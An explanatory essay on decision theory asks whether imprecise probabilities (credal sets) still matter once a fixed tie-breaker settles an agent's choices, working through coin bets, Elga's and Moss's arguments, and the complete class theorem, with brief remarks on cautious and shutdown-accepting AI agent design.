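# Whether imprecise probabilities do any work once a tie-breaker fixes an agent's choices

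## Sets of probabilities, undecided choices and tie-breakers

Imprecise probabilities represent uncertain belief with a set of probability functions, where orthodox theory uses a single one. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and engineers use them when the evidence is too thin or too mixed to support an exact number. A single probability function ranks all of an agent's options, allowing for ties, but a set of functions often doesn't. The agent still has to act, so it needs a further rule, called a tie-breaker. Critics argue that once an agent has a fixed tie-breaker, its set of probabilities serves no further purpose.

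### Expected utility with one probability

Orthodox decision theory describes an agent by two functions. A probability function gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1, and a utility function measures how much the agent values each outcome. The agent takes an option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the agent learns E, it updates by conditionalization, so its new probability for any proposition X is its old probability for X given E. An agent that does all this with one probability function is a precise Bayesian.

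Let H be the proposition that a certain coin lands heads on its next toss. Someone offers the agent a bet: win $10 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false. Assume, as Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, does for convenience, that utility is linear in dollars. Each dollar then matters as much as the last, and expected utility is just expected money. If p is the agent's probability for H, the bet is worth

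10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

dollars, and declining is worth 0. An agent with p = 0.6 expects to gain $2 and takes the bet. With p = 0.4 it expects to lose $2 and declines. At exactly 0.5 both options come to 0, and it may do either.

### From one probability to a credal set

If someone has tossed the coin thousands of times, p comes from the record. In Elga's example of the opposite situation, a stranger pulls objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics or symmetries from which to work out the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga grants that it is very natural to answer with a range, such as 10 to 80 percent, but goes on to defend exact probabilities.

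In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton prompts a similar reaction with the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, which sounds silly. A reader commented on the post that 0.5 is just as much a point estimate, and that the extra digits only suggest more confidence in the number than anyone could have. The comment seems right on that point, so the rain example alone cannot justify using ranges.

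A better argument compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A precise Bayesian with no reason to favor either side gives both coins 0.5, despite having far more evidence about the first. Precise Bayesians can answer that the next toss will change the probability for the untested coin a good deal and hardly change it for the tested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) accepts that this records the difference in evidence, but objects that it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, a preference that does not seem unreasonable.

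Philosophers who defend ranges, such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce, are making a claim about evidence, not computing power. They think a perfect reasoner with the same information would have no exact probability either, so the range is not an error bar around a true degree of belief that the agent has yet to find.

Suppose the agent knows only that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. (Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, works through nearly the same case, with 28 and 70 percent.) The set of probability functions that represents the agent's beliefs, which Levi calls a credal set, then contains every function with P(H) from 0.3 to 0.7. If H is the only proposition considered, the set and the interval are equivalent. With several propositions, the set can also carry information that a list of intervals leaves out, such as whether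 two propositions are independent. When the agent gets new evidence, it conditionalizes each function separately, and the results form its new credal set.

*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in defense of imprecision, concedes that the exact endpoints of such an interval are arbitrary, such as 0.3 rather than 0.31. It argues that a set with somewhat arbitrary endpoints is still less arbitrary than one exact number.

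### What the credal set ranks and what it leaves open

One option ranks above another in the unanimity ranking if every function in the credal set gives it higher expected utility. The rule goes back to the economist Truman Bewley. The bet's value rises linearly with p, so it is enough to check the two ends of the interval. The table gives expected values in dollars and includes a slightly better bet for later use.

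| Option | P(H) = 0.3 | P(H) = 0.5 | P(H) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: win $10 if H, lose $10 if not | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Same bet plus $1: win $11 if H, lose $9 if not | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bet is worth more than declining by some functions and less by others, so the unanimity ranking puts neither above the other. The ranking does settle some choices. For example, the expected value of a bet that wins $20 on H and loses $5 otherwise ranges from $2.50 to $12.50, so it ranks above declining, and the agent should take it.

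Two notions of a permitted choice build on this. Both are relative to a menu, which is the set of options available at one choice. An option is maximal if no other option on the menu beats it in the unanimity ranking. It is E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility according to at least one probability function in the credal set. When the menu consists of the $10 bet and declining, both options are maximal because neither beats the other. Both are also E-admissible, because the bet maximizes expected utility for every P(H) from 0.5 to 0.7, and declining does so from 0.3 to 0.5.

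E-admissibility and maximality had to agree here because the menu has only two options. Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, and notes that the two notions coincide on any two-option menu. If declining does not beat the bet by every function, then the bet does at least as well as declining by at least one function. Since there are no other options, the bet is best by that function. On larger menus, an option can be maximal without being E-admissible.

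### Gaps and exact ties

An agent with this credal set is undecided about the $10 bet. A precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 has no preference about it either, but the small-improvement test distinguishes the two. If the bet pays $1 more whichever way the coin lands, the precise Bayesian expects to gain $1 and takes it, as they would for an extra cent. For the agent with the credal set, the improved bet's expected value ranges from −$3 to +$5, so the agent is still undecided.

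The precise Bayesian was at an exact tie between two options of equal expected utility, so any improvement to one would settle the choice. The other agent faces a gap, a pair of options that the unanimity ranking leaves unranked even after a small improvement to one of them. A gap has a definite size, and in this example the bet ranks above declining only once the sweetener exceeds $4, and below declining only once someone takes more than $4 out of the bet.

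The test predates its use with credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to work in the 1950s by Leonard Savage and by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, someone could go into law or play the clarinet for a living, and neither path looks like the better one. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. So, according to the argument, neither career is better and they are not equally good.

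Critics reply that one career may well be better, or the two equal, without our being able to tell which, or that the word "better" is too vague to settle the matter. This reply has some force against Raz's example, which depends on an intuition about the improved career. A credal set needs no such intuition, because it follows arithmetically from the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 that the extra dollar does not settle which option is better. A critic would have to reject the interval itself and say that the agent really has one probability for H and does not know it.

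An old view in economics is that a gap in an agent's preferences cannot show in behavior, because in any actual choice the agent picks something and so reveals a preference. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this. They weaken a standard axiom about the consistency of choices across menus, and argue that an observer may then be able to tell an indifferent agent from an undecided one by what it chooses. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, used people's choices between riskless options in a laboratory experiment to distinguish indifference from indecision.

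However, a couple of choices will not always reveal a gap in an agent's ranking. Suppose the agent declines the $10 bet and then declines the version with the extra dollar. A precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.4 would do the same, since they would value the two bets at −$2 and −$1. So although the small-improvement test shows that the agent's ranking has a gap, it does not by itself show that an observer could find it.

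### Four tie-breakers

A tie-breaker is a fixed, deterministic rule that picks one option when the credal set permits several. Because the rule is deterministic, the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The name is slightly unfortunate, since such a rule mainly settles gaps, where the credal set leaves the options unranked, though it also breaks exact ties. Four tie-breakers matter for what follows.

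The midpoint rule evaluates every option by the middle of the probability interval, here P(H) = 0.5. An agent who follows it takes the bet with the extra dollar, because that bet has an expected value of +$1 at the midpoint. Accepting the original $10 bet ties with declining it, so the rule needs a convention for ties, such as declining. Elga objects that a rule this exact defeats the purpose of giving up exact probabilities.

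A default rule selects a designated option, such as declining or asking someone, whenever the agent is undecided. If the default is to decline, the agent turns down the $10 bet and the improved one, and accepts only when the sweetener exceeds $4. The default can also be whatever is already in place. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes Bewley's theory this way, using the example of a doctor who switches from an established treatment to a new one only if there are good reasons to. The credal set determines when the agent falls back on the default, but not what the default is.

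Sometimes a default rule gives no answer. Suppose the agent can decline, take the $10 bet on H with $5 added, or take the mirror-image bet against H with $5 added. Each bet is worth between $1 and $9, so both are better than declining on every probability function in the agent's set, but neither is better than the other on every function. This rules out declining, which is the default, so the agent needs a second rule to choose between the bets.

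The best-worst-case rule, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions in the credal set is highest. The lowest expected utility is −$4 for the $10 bet and 0 for declining, so the agent declines. The agent also declines the improved bet, for which it is −$3. Troffaes proves that the rule selects only maximal options, so it can serve as a tie-breaker.

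Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) connected this rule to the unanimity ranking. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) restates their result. Suppose a complete ranking never contradicts the unanimity ranking and also follows a principle called default to certainty, which puts a sure outcome above an uncertain option unless the unanimity ranking places the uncertain option at least as high. Given some standard background axioms, that complete ranking must order options by their worst case, as this rule does. Declining is a sure $0, so this rule and the default of declining agree about the coin.

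If the agent already holds the $10 bet and may hand it back for free, the expected values are the same as before, but the two rules lead to different choices. The agent keeps the bet under a default rule that protects the status quo and hands it back under the best-worst-case rule.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized learning agent that starts with one prior over possible models of the world and updates it. The agent then selects models from most to least probable until they cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and follows the plan with the best worst case among them. Because this set of models comes from a single probability distribution, worst-case caution does not require an agent to begin with imprecise beliefs.

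The last of the four tie-breakers takes the permitted option with the least side effects, which requires a measure that neither the probabilities nor the dollars supply. One candidate, Attainable Utility Preservation, scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. A bet on a coin has hardly any side effects, but if the agent had to empty an account that other people rely on to cover the stake, it would decline. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives low impact a much stronger role, as one of five criteria in strict order of priority, ahead of success at the task. As a tie-breaker, low impact matters only when expected utility doesn't settle the choice.

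Some researchers hope that imprecise probabilities would make an AI agent safer, because an agent that acts only when every probability function in its credal set supports the same action would decline to act, or ask a person, when its evidence doesn't settle what to do. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends similar caution for a system unsure whether its plan is permissible. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a machine should be able to defer to people when it is uncertain what they want.

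## The objection, premise by premise

Benavoli and colleagues hold that AI safety requires incomplete preferences, that is, a ranking with gaps. Their solution for getting a machine to accept being shut down also relies on giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the machine's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can outweigh it. A designer could build the same priority into an agent with one exact prior. Critics of imprecise probabilities think the gaps are unnecessary too, because once an agent with gaps has a tie-breaker, a precise Bayesian could do whatever that agent does.

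1. An agent with a credal set and a fixed tie-breaker makes one determinate choice from every menu.
2. Some precise Bayesian, perhaps with an odd prior or an odd utility function, makes the same choices.
3. How safe an agent is depends only on what it does.
4. So the credal set contributes nothing to safety that the tie-breaker does not.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition if the tie-breaker covers every case. The default of declining needs a second rule to cover them all. The premise doesn't apply to an agent that picks at random among its permitted options.

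Premise 3 is plausible if "what it does" includes asking questions and giving reports. Suppose the agent tells its operator that its probability for H lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A precise Bayesian then makes the same choices only if it gives the same report. The premise would be less plausible if "what it does" covered bets but not reports, although it would then be easier to find a precise Bayesian that matches the agent.

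Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose an agent that declines by default is offered a $20 ticket that pays $100 if H is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent's probability for H runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the ticket is worth at least $30, so the agent buys it. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the ticket may be worth only $10, so the agent declines. The tie-breaker is the same in both cases, so it can't be the only source of the agent's caution. The premises do support a weaker conclusion, that designers could replace the credal set and the tie-breaker together with one prior and one utility function. That would still refute the view that safety requires imprecision, and it depends almost entirely on premise 2.

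### Four meanings of "the same choices"

Premise 2 could mean four things, some much harder to prove than others. The $100 ticket illustrates the differences. On the original interval it is worth between $30 and $70, so an agent that declines when undecided buys a ticket only below $30 and sells one only above $70.

The weakest reading is single-choice equivalence. Suppose the agent declines the ticket at $40. A precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.35 values the ticket at $35 and also declines. When the menu has two options, such a match always exists, because every permitted option is then E-admissible. If we allow odd utility functions, we can match a choice from any menu by assigning a utility of 1 to taking the chosen option and 0 to taking any other.

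Single-policy equivalence covers a complete plan for one known course of events. The proof is again short if the agent selects an E-admissible policy, since by definition some probability function in the credal set makes that policy best. But that function depends on the course of events. Suppose one copy of the agent knows it will be offered only the ticket at $40. It declines, so a matching prior must give H a probability of at most 0.4. A second copy, with the same credal set and tie-breaker, knows it will be offered only $60 to issue such a ticket, which means promising to pay $100 if H is true. The expected profit ranges from −$10 to +$30, so this copy also declines, and a matching prior must give H a probability of at least 0.6.

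A record of one run also doesn't show what else the agent would have been willing to do. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off toward one of them. Anyone who sees its direction can predict where it will end up, but can't conclude from this that the mule ranked that option higher.

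Every-menu equivalence requires one prior and one utility function that match the agent's choice from every menu it might face. If utility is linear in dollars, the two copies' refusals already rule this out, because no probability is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. The offers have to be alternatives, because an agent that expected both and refused both would forgo a sure $20. Elga's main argument depends on a pair of bets like that. A precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 could still refuse both offers if it valued declining in itself at more than $10, but the critic would then have to show that the same utility function also fits every other menu.

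The strongest reading of the objection is every-task equivalence. Designers may give the same agent many tasks, each with its own utility function, without changing its beliefs. The critic then needs one prior that works for every task, plus a general recipe for any odd utilities, such as an extra $10 for declining. That bonus has no value to an agent whose task is to minimize days of delay, so the recipe would have to supply a counterpart in days.

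Economists are familiar with the gap between a finite record of choices and every possible choice. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes to test language models with representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective rationalizes them. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the objective is a prior and a utility function, and the axioms apply to the agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison. Nobody can observe all those preferences, so Andrews turns to theorems about finite records. One of them, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers an agent that divides a budget among securities, each of which pays out in one possible state of the world. It gives the exact condition under which some prior and some concave utility function for money fit the recorded purchases.

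Passing this kind of test isn't enough to establish premise 2. Andrews notes that in a simpler test of consumer choices, many utility functions may fit the same finite record and can disagree about the next choice. Andrews also warns that a model can pass with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function. Andrews recommends giving a language model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree from role to role. Requiring equivalence on every task is therefore stricter than the standard Andrews would apply to language models.

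The argument about safety requires at least every-menu equivalence. Suppose engineers see the agent decline the ticket at $40 and replace it with the precise Bayesian whose P(H) is 0.35. Later someone offers $60 for issuing a ticket. The original agent would have declined, but its replacement expects a profit of $25 and accepts, at the risk of losing $40. The engineers wanted a cautious agent, and the swap removed that caution even though the two agents agreed on the only choice anyone had seen. For each choice, there is some precise Bayesian who makes it, but it doesn't follow that a single precise Bayesian makes all of them, which designers would need in order to swap one agent for the other.

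Single-policy equivalence is enough, however, for designers who know the whole course of events in advance, because they only need a prior that fits the one relevant plan. A machine that repeats one operation in a closed plant might nearly meet this condition. For an agent that takes on whatever tasks its users bring, the relevant standard is every-task equivalence.

### Elga's case against strict rules

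Elga gives an earlier, philosophical version of the objection that doesn't concern safety. He argues that anyone who allows rational agents to have imprecise probabilities must explain how those probabilities constrain action, and then he rejects the possible explanations one by one. Permissive rules let the agent accept or decline any bet that its probabilities don't settle. Elga rejects them because they allow the agent to turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. Strict rules avoid this result by fixing the exact odds at which the agent should bet.

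His example of a strict rule is the midpoint rule. For the stranger's bag, the midpoint between 10 and 80 percent is 45 percent. Under this rule, the agent should pay any amount up to $45, and no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste.

Elga argues that if the evidence about the bag is too unspecific to single out one probability, it would be very strange for the same evidence to single out one price. And if an exact price is acceptable, there was no good reason to object to an exact probability. The midpoint rule therefore "robs unsharp probabilities of their point", and Elga draws the same conclusion about every other strict rule.

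Elga also wrote in the original paper that such rules require agents to bet just as if they had precise probabilities, which is a strong form of premise 2. He withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), after Sarah Moss constructed an agent that follows the midpoint rule and bets as no rational agent with precise probabilities would.

Suppose an urn holds red, blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and the agent's probability for each color runs from 0 to 1. The midpoint is 0.5 for each color, so the agent values a $100 ticket on any one color at $50 and will buy it for $45. No probability function can assign 0.45 or more to each of the three colors, because the total would exceed 1. An agent that bought all three tickets at that price would pay $135 for a guaranteed $100.

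A defender could repair the rule by choosing one function from the credal set and always acting on it. The urn agent might use the function that gives each color one third. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, considers this version and asks in what sense that function is not just the agent's precise state of belief. If the agent also conditionalizes the chosen function on what it learns, it behaves like a precise Bayesian on every menu and under every task. Premise 2 is then true on all four readings, and the objection succeeds against this tie-breaker.

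### Two complaints with different answers

Elga's complaint concerns what the evidence can justify, while the complaint about safety concerns what the agent does, so the retraction affects them differently. For Elga, the midpoint rule's mismatch with every precise Bayesian makes the rule even worse than he had claimed. For the critic who argues from safety, the same mismatch removes premise 2, though this is little help to a defender if the difference consists in paying $135 for $100.

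Someone could also accept that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities but doubt that having one improves an agent's choices. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* addresses this practical question and disputes the claim that ambiguity aversion (a preference for known chances over unknown ones) is desirable.

A defender can answer Elga with a tie-breaker that doesn't produce a single price. The agent that declines when undecided buys the $100 ticket below $30, sells one above $70, and does neither in between. The width of that range reflects how little the evidence settles. Elga could reply that $30 and $70 are exact figures too, and that evidence too thin to support 0.5 can hardly support 0.3. That seems right about the endpoints, but it is an objection to precise intervals in general. It doesn't show that this agent bets as if it had one exact probability.

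Another answer is that exact conduct doesn't have to express an exact belief. Lennertz adopts Moss's idea that an agent with imprecise beliefs acts by identifying with one precise probability within its range. Lennertz explains identifying as acceptance, which means taking something as a premise for a particular purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of the trial. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, the subcontractors on a building project quote price ranges, and the planner sets an exact budget by accepting that every job will cost the top of its range, without believing that they all will.

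This works better for some tie-breakers than for others. The best-worst-case rule resembles the planner's budget, since it uses P(H) = 0.3 for deciding whether to buy the ticket and 0.7 for deciding whether to sell one. No single probability guides all the agent's choices, so none is an obvious candidate for a hidden exact belief. An agent that accepts the same probability function for every purpose and at all times is much harder to distinguish from one that believes it, and Lennertz raises this difficulty for the generalized midpoint rule.

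A third possible answer is that the designer chooses the tie-breaker, so the evidence fixes only the interval, not a price. But a precise Bayesian can say much the same about the choice of a prior. Elga requires a rational agent to have exact probabilities but leaves open whether the evidence permits several exact probability functions.

None of these answers automatically applies to the complaint about safety. The distinction between accepting and believing doesn't help, because premise 3 makes the agent's state of mind relevant only where it affects what the agent does. The separate buying and selling prices do help, because they are a difference in behavior that the critic has to explain with some prior and utility function. A defender can also insist on the stronger readings of premise 2, or point out that the width of the interval determines when the tie-breaker applies.

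### The engineering version

AI researchers raise a blunter form of the objection in forum exchanges about agents designed to accept being shut down. They argue that if an agent with complete preferences, one that ranks every pair of options, could have produced the behavior, designers should build that agent instead. Designers who would be content with any of several complete rankings can pick one arbitrarily and do without a credal set or a tie-breaker. This is good advice whenever designers can work out in advance, for every situation that matters, which prior and utility function to install. But such an agent is easiest to identify after the behavior is on record, and designers must choose a prior before they know what offers the agent will get.

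## When a single prior does reproduce the agent

Well-established theorems from statistics and game theory give some support to the advice to replace the credal set with a single prior, because they supply a matching prior for a wide range of choices. Below, utility stays linear in dollars, so the critic may pick any prior but may not change the utility function.

### Tie-breakers that select one function

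The easiest case for the critic is still a tie-breaker that selects one probability function from the credal set, so that the agent always acts on that function. The midpoint rule does this when H is the only uncertain proposition.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, discuss replacing a set of distributions with one representative member and acting on that member alone. The best-known way to choose that member is the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution in the set. For an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, that is 0.5, the same as the midpoint. For an interval from 0.6 to 0.9, it is 0.6, the value closest to even odds, while the midpoint is 0.75. Acting on either value makes the agent a precise Bayesian at any one time, but Grünwald and Dawid warn that selecting by maximum entropy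 is incompatible with Bayesian updating, so the agent may stop matching a precise Bayesian once it learns something.

Conversely, if a precise Bayesian replaces the agent and never reverses the unanimity ranking, its prior must lie in the credal set. This result assumes that the set is closed (it includes its endpoints) and convex (it contains every average of its members).

For the coin, one ticket is enough to show that the replacement's prior for H must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose an agent with the single prior P(H) = 0.8 can buy a ticket for $75 that pays $100 if H. Every function in the credal set gives the ticket an expected value of $70 or less, so the unanimity ranking puts declining above buying. The agent with the single prior values the ticket at $80 and buys it. Any other prior above 0.7 also violates the ranking, because an agent with that prior would buy at some price just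 over $70. An agent with a prior below 0.3 would violate it by selling a ticket for less than $30.

With more than two states, the argument uses the separating hyperplane theorem. Each probability function is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities it assigns to the states. If a probability function Q lies outside a closed convex credal set, a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates Q from the set. The coefficients in the surface's equation are the payoffs of a bet, one for each state. For some price, the bet's expected payoff is below that price under every function in the credal set and above it under Q. At that price, the unanimity ranking puts declining above buying, and expected payoff under Q gives the opposite ranking.

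Both provisos matter. If the interval left out its endpoint 0.7, a replacement with P(H) = 0.7 would lie outside the set but still never reverse a unanimous ranking. If the set held only the two functions with P(H) = 0.3 and P(H) = 0.7, its unanimity ranking would be the same as the full interval's, because expected value is linear in P(H). A replacement with P(H) = 0.5 would then never reverse a unanimous ranking, even though it lies outside the set.

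The result also depends on a fixed utility function. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, explains that a set of probabilities paired with one given utility function is typically convex, so separation arguments apply. When the agent's utilities are also imprecise, the set of probability-utility pairs is typically not convex and may even be disconnected.

A designer who wants to keep the agent's settled judgments must therefore use the credal set to identify the acceptable priors, even if they can discard the set after picking one. The result doesn't cover completed rankings that don't maximize expected utility, such as the one the best-worst-case rule gives.

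### The complete class theorem

If a tie-breaker selects no single function, the critic can try to match one policy at a time. Suppose the agent will choose between f, which pays $10 if H is true, and g, which pays $10 if H is false. Before choosing, the agent gets a report about the coin. The report is right 60 percent of the time, whichever way the coin lands. The agent has four non-randomized policies.

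| Policy | Expected payoff if H | Expected payoff if not H | Optimal when P(H) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take f | 10 | 0 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Follow the report | 6 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Always take g | 0 | 10 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Do the opposite of the report | 4 | 4 | never |

On a graph with the payoff if H on the horizontal axis and the payoff if not H on the vertical axis, the four policies are the corners of a kite-shaped figure. If the agent can also mix policies, using a random device with known odds to decide which one to carry out, the mixtures fill in the whole figure. For example, tossing a fair coin between always taking f and following the report gives the point (8, 3), halfway between those two corners. A deterministic tie-breaker can select a mixture because the randomizing is part of the option.

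One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Following the report dominates doing the opposite. The undominated policies lie along the upper right edge of the figure, from (0, 10) through (6, 6) to (10, 0).

The complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald in 1947, is about these policies. If there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and the agent may mix, then every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some prior over the states. A set of policies is a complete class if every policy outside it is dominated by some policy in it, and the policies that are optimal for some prior form such a class. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

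The proof for two states needs only a ruler. Take an undominated policy with payoffs (a, b). Because the agent may mix, the set of available points is convex. Now consider the region of points that lie both above (a, b) and to the right of it. That region is convex too, and it contains no available point, since such a point would dominate (a, b). Two convex sets with no point in common always have a line between them. Since (a, b) belongs to the available set and sits at the corner of the better region, the line must run through it. Its equation has the form

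px + qy = pa + qb,

with every available point on the side where px + qy is at most pa + qb, and the better region on the other side. Neither p nor q can be negative. If p were negative, moving far enough to the right inside the better region would push px + qy down without limit and cross the line. So we can rescale p and q until they add up to 1, and treat them as the probabilities of H and not H. By that prior, no available policy has a higher expected payoff than (a, b), which is what the theorem requires. With n states, a hyperplane takes the place of the line, and its n coefficients form the prior.

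The slope of the line gives the odds. Moving along the edge from (6, 6) to (10, 0) gains $4 if H is true and loses $6 if it is false, so the expected change is zero when P(H) = 0.6. The mixture at (8, 3) lies on this edge, so 0.6 is the only probability that fits it. The option of following the report is at a corner, where lines of many slopes touch the figure, so any P(H) from 0.4 to 0.6 fits it.

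The proof of the complete class theorem needs mixtures of actions to make the set of payoffs convex. *Complete Class*, an essay that presents the theorem as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory, gives an example with four actions and two possible worlds. Three of the actions each dominate the fourth, so the agent can ignore it. Of these three, the first is worth 2 in either world, and the others are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). No prior makes the first action best, yet neither of the others dominates it. If the agent can choose between those two by tossing a fair coin, its expected payoff is 5.5 in either world, so the coin toss dominates the first action.

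Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) prove a stronger form of the theorem in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*. If a policy with bounded expected losses is optimal for no prior, then some other policy beats it in every state by at least a fixed margin. An agent that is free to mix and still chooses such a policy therefore does worse than it could have in every state. The proof also covers infinitely many states, provided that "finitely additive" priors are allowed. Under these priors, the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities need not add up to the probability that one of them is true.

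This argument assumes that the agent compares whole policies at the start and carries out the one it picks. It doesn't assume that the agent thinks in probabilities or has complete preferences, though what the theorem implies for agents with incomplete preferences is disputed.

### Keeping the prior inside the credal set

The complete class theorem may supply a prior outside the agent's set. For example, suppose a bet wins $11 if H and loses $9 if not. Neither the bet nor f dominates the other, because the bet pays $1 more than f if H and $9 less if not. The bet has the higher expected value only when P(H) is above 0.9, so f is better on every function in the agent's set, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.95 could therefore choose the bet over f, but our agent never would.

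A stronger result in Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* removes this mismatch. If the menu contains all mixtures of its options, and the credal set is again closed and convex, then every maximal option is optimal for some prior in the set. The maximal and E-admissible options on such menus are therefore the same, as Troffaes also notes.

The proof reuses the drawing, now with each option's expected value at P(H) = 0.3 on the horizontal axis and at P(H) = 0.7 on the vertical axis. Always taking f becomes the point (3, 7), always taking g becomes (7, 3), and following the report stays at (6, 6). Since expected value is linear in P(H), one option has a higher expected value than another under every function in the set exactly when it is higher on both axes. A maximal option therefore has no available point above and to the right of it, and the earlier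 argument gives a separating line. The line's two coefficients are now weights on the functions with P(H) = 0.3 and P(H) = 0.7. Averaging 0.3 and 0.7 by those weights gives a value of P(H) in the interval for which the option is optimal.

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, prove a general version in the same way, by treating each probability function in the set as a state of the world. So if a tie-breaker respects the unanimity ranking, then for each menu with mixtures the critic has a prior that reproduces the agent's choice, and that prior lies within the agent's own range.

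Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, had already concluded from Wald's theorem that an agent's preferences may conflict with expected utility theory even though it always chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, state the conditions for this more fully. The agent must be able to randomize and to commit to the result.

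Their example uses two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person bets on white, green or yellow and wins a prize if that color is drawn. No prior makes white the best bet, because every prior gives green or yellow a probability of at least 50 percent. Many people bet on white anyway to avoid the unknown urn. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that they could toss a fair coin to choose between green and yellow, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains. But once the coin has selected green, they face an ordinary bet on green, which they liked less than white to begin with. They may keep tossing and end up betting on white after all.

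Kuzmics and colleagues tested this in the laboratory. Some subjects could choose a coin toss as a fourth option, which a third party would carry out for them, so commitment was not a problem. These subjects first watched two short videos. One explained Raiffa's argument, and the other made the opposing point that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Afterward, 23 percent of them bet on white, compared with 58 percent of subjects who saw similar videos but could only imagine a coin toss. The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the data, but the difference is large and suggests that the theorem describes what people do only when the mixture is a real option.

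An agent can sometimes get the effect of a mixture without tossing a coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics study limit orders, which tell a broker in advance what to do at each price. The agent that declines when undecided buys the $100 ticket on H below $30 and sells one above $70. Suppose it has to place its order before it learns the price, which is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100 and has no bearing on H.

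The agent could write its usual habits into the order, but it would do better on average with an order to buy at any price below $50 and sell at any price above it. Compared with the first order, this one adds a 20 percent chance of buying at an average price of $40 and a 20 percent chance of selling at an average price of $60. The value of the ticket cancels out, so the agent gains an extra $4 on average whether or not H is true. Every function in the credal set therefore ranks the second order above the first, and a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 would place that same order.

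This helps the critic a good deal, since one prior reproduces the agent's choices across a whole schedule of prices, including prices at which the agent would have refused to trade if it had seen them first. But the agent has to choose the schedule as a single policy. If it sees a price of $40 before deciding, it still declines to trade.

### Worst-case choice and the least favorable prior

The best-worst-case rule looks unlike expected utility maximization because it evaluates different options with different probability functions. It evaluates f at P(H) = 0.3 and g at P(H) = 0.7, which gives each an expected value of $3. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places the rule between two extremes. If the credal set contains only one function, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization, and if the set contains every possible prior, the rule evaluates each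 option by its worst outcome, however unlikely.

Without the report, the menu consists of f, g and all their mixtures. A mixture that gives f with probability m and g otherwise is worth 7 − 4m dollars at P(H) = 0.3 and 3 + 4m dollars at P(H) = 0.7. The lower of these two values is highest when they are equal, at m = 0.5, so the agent tosses a fair coin. This even mixture is worth $5 throughout the interval. It is also optimal for a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5, since nothing on the menu is worth more than $5 at that prior.

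The match holds on every menu with mixtures. Let V be the highest worst-case value on such a menu, and plot every option by its values at 0.3 and 0.7 as before. No option has both coordinates above V, so a line separates the available points from the region above and to the right of (V, V). As in the previous proof, the line yields a prior in the credal set, and by that prior no option is worth more than V. The worst-case choice has both coordinates at V or higher, so by that prior it is worth at least V and is therefore optimal.

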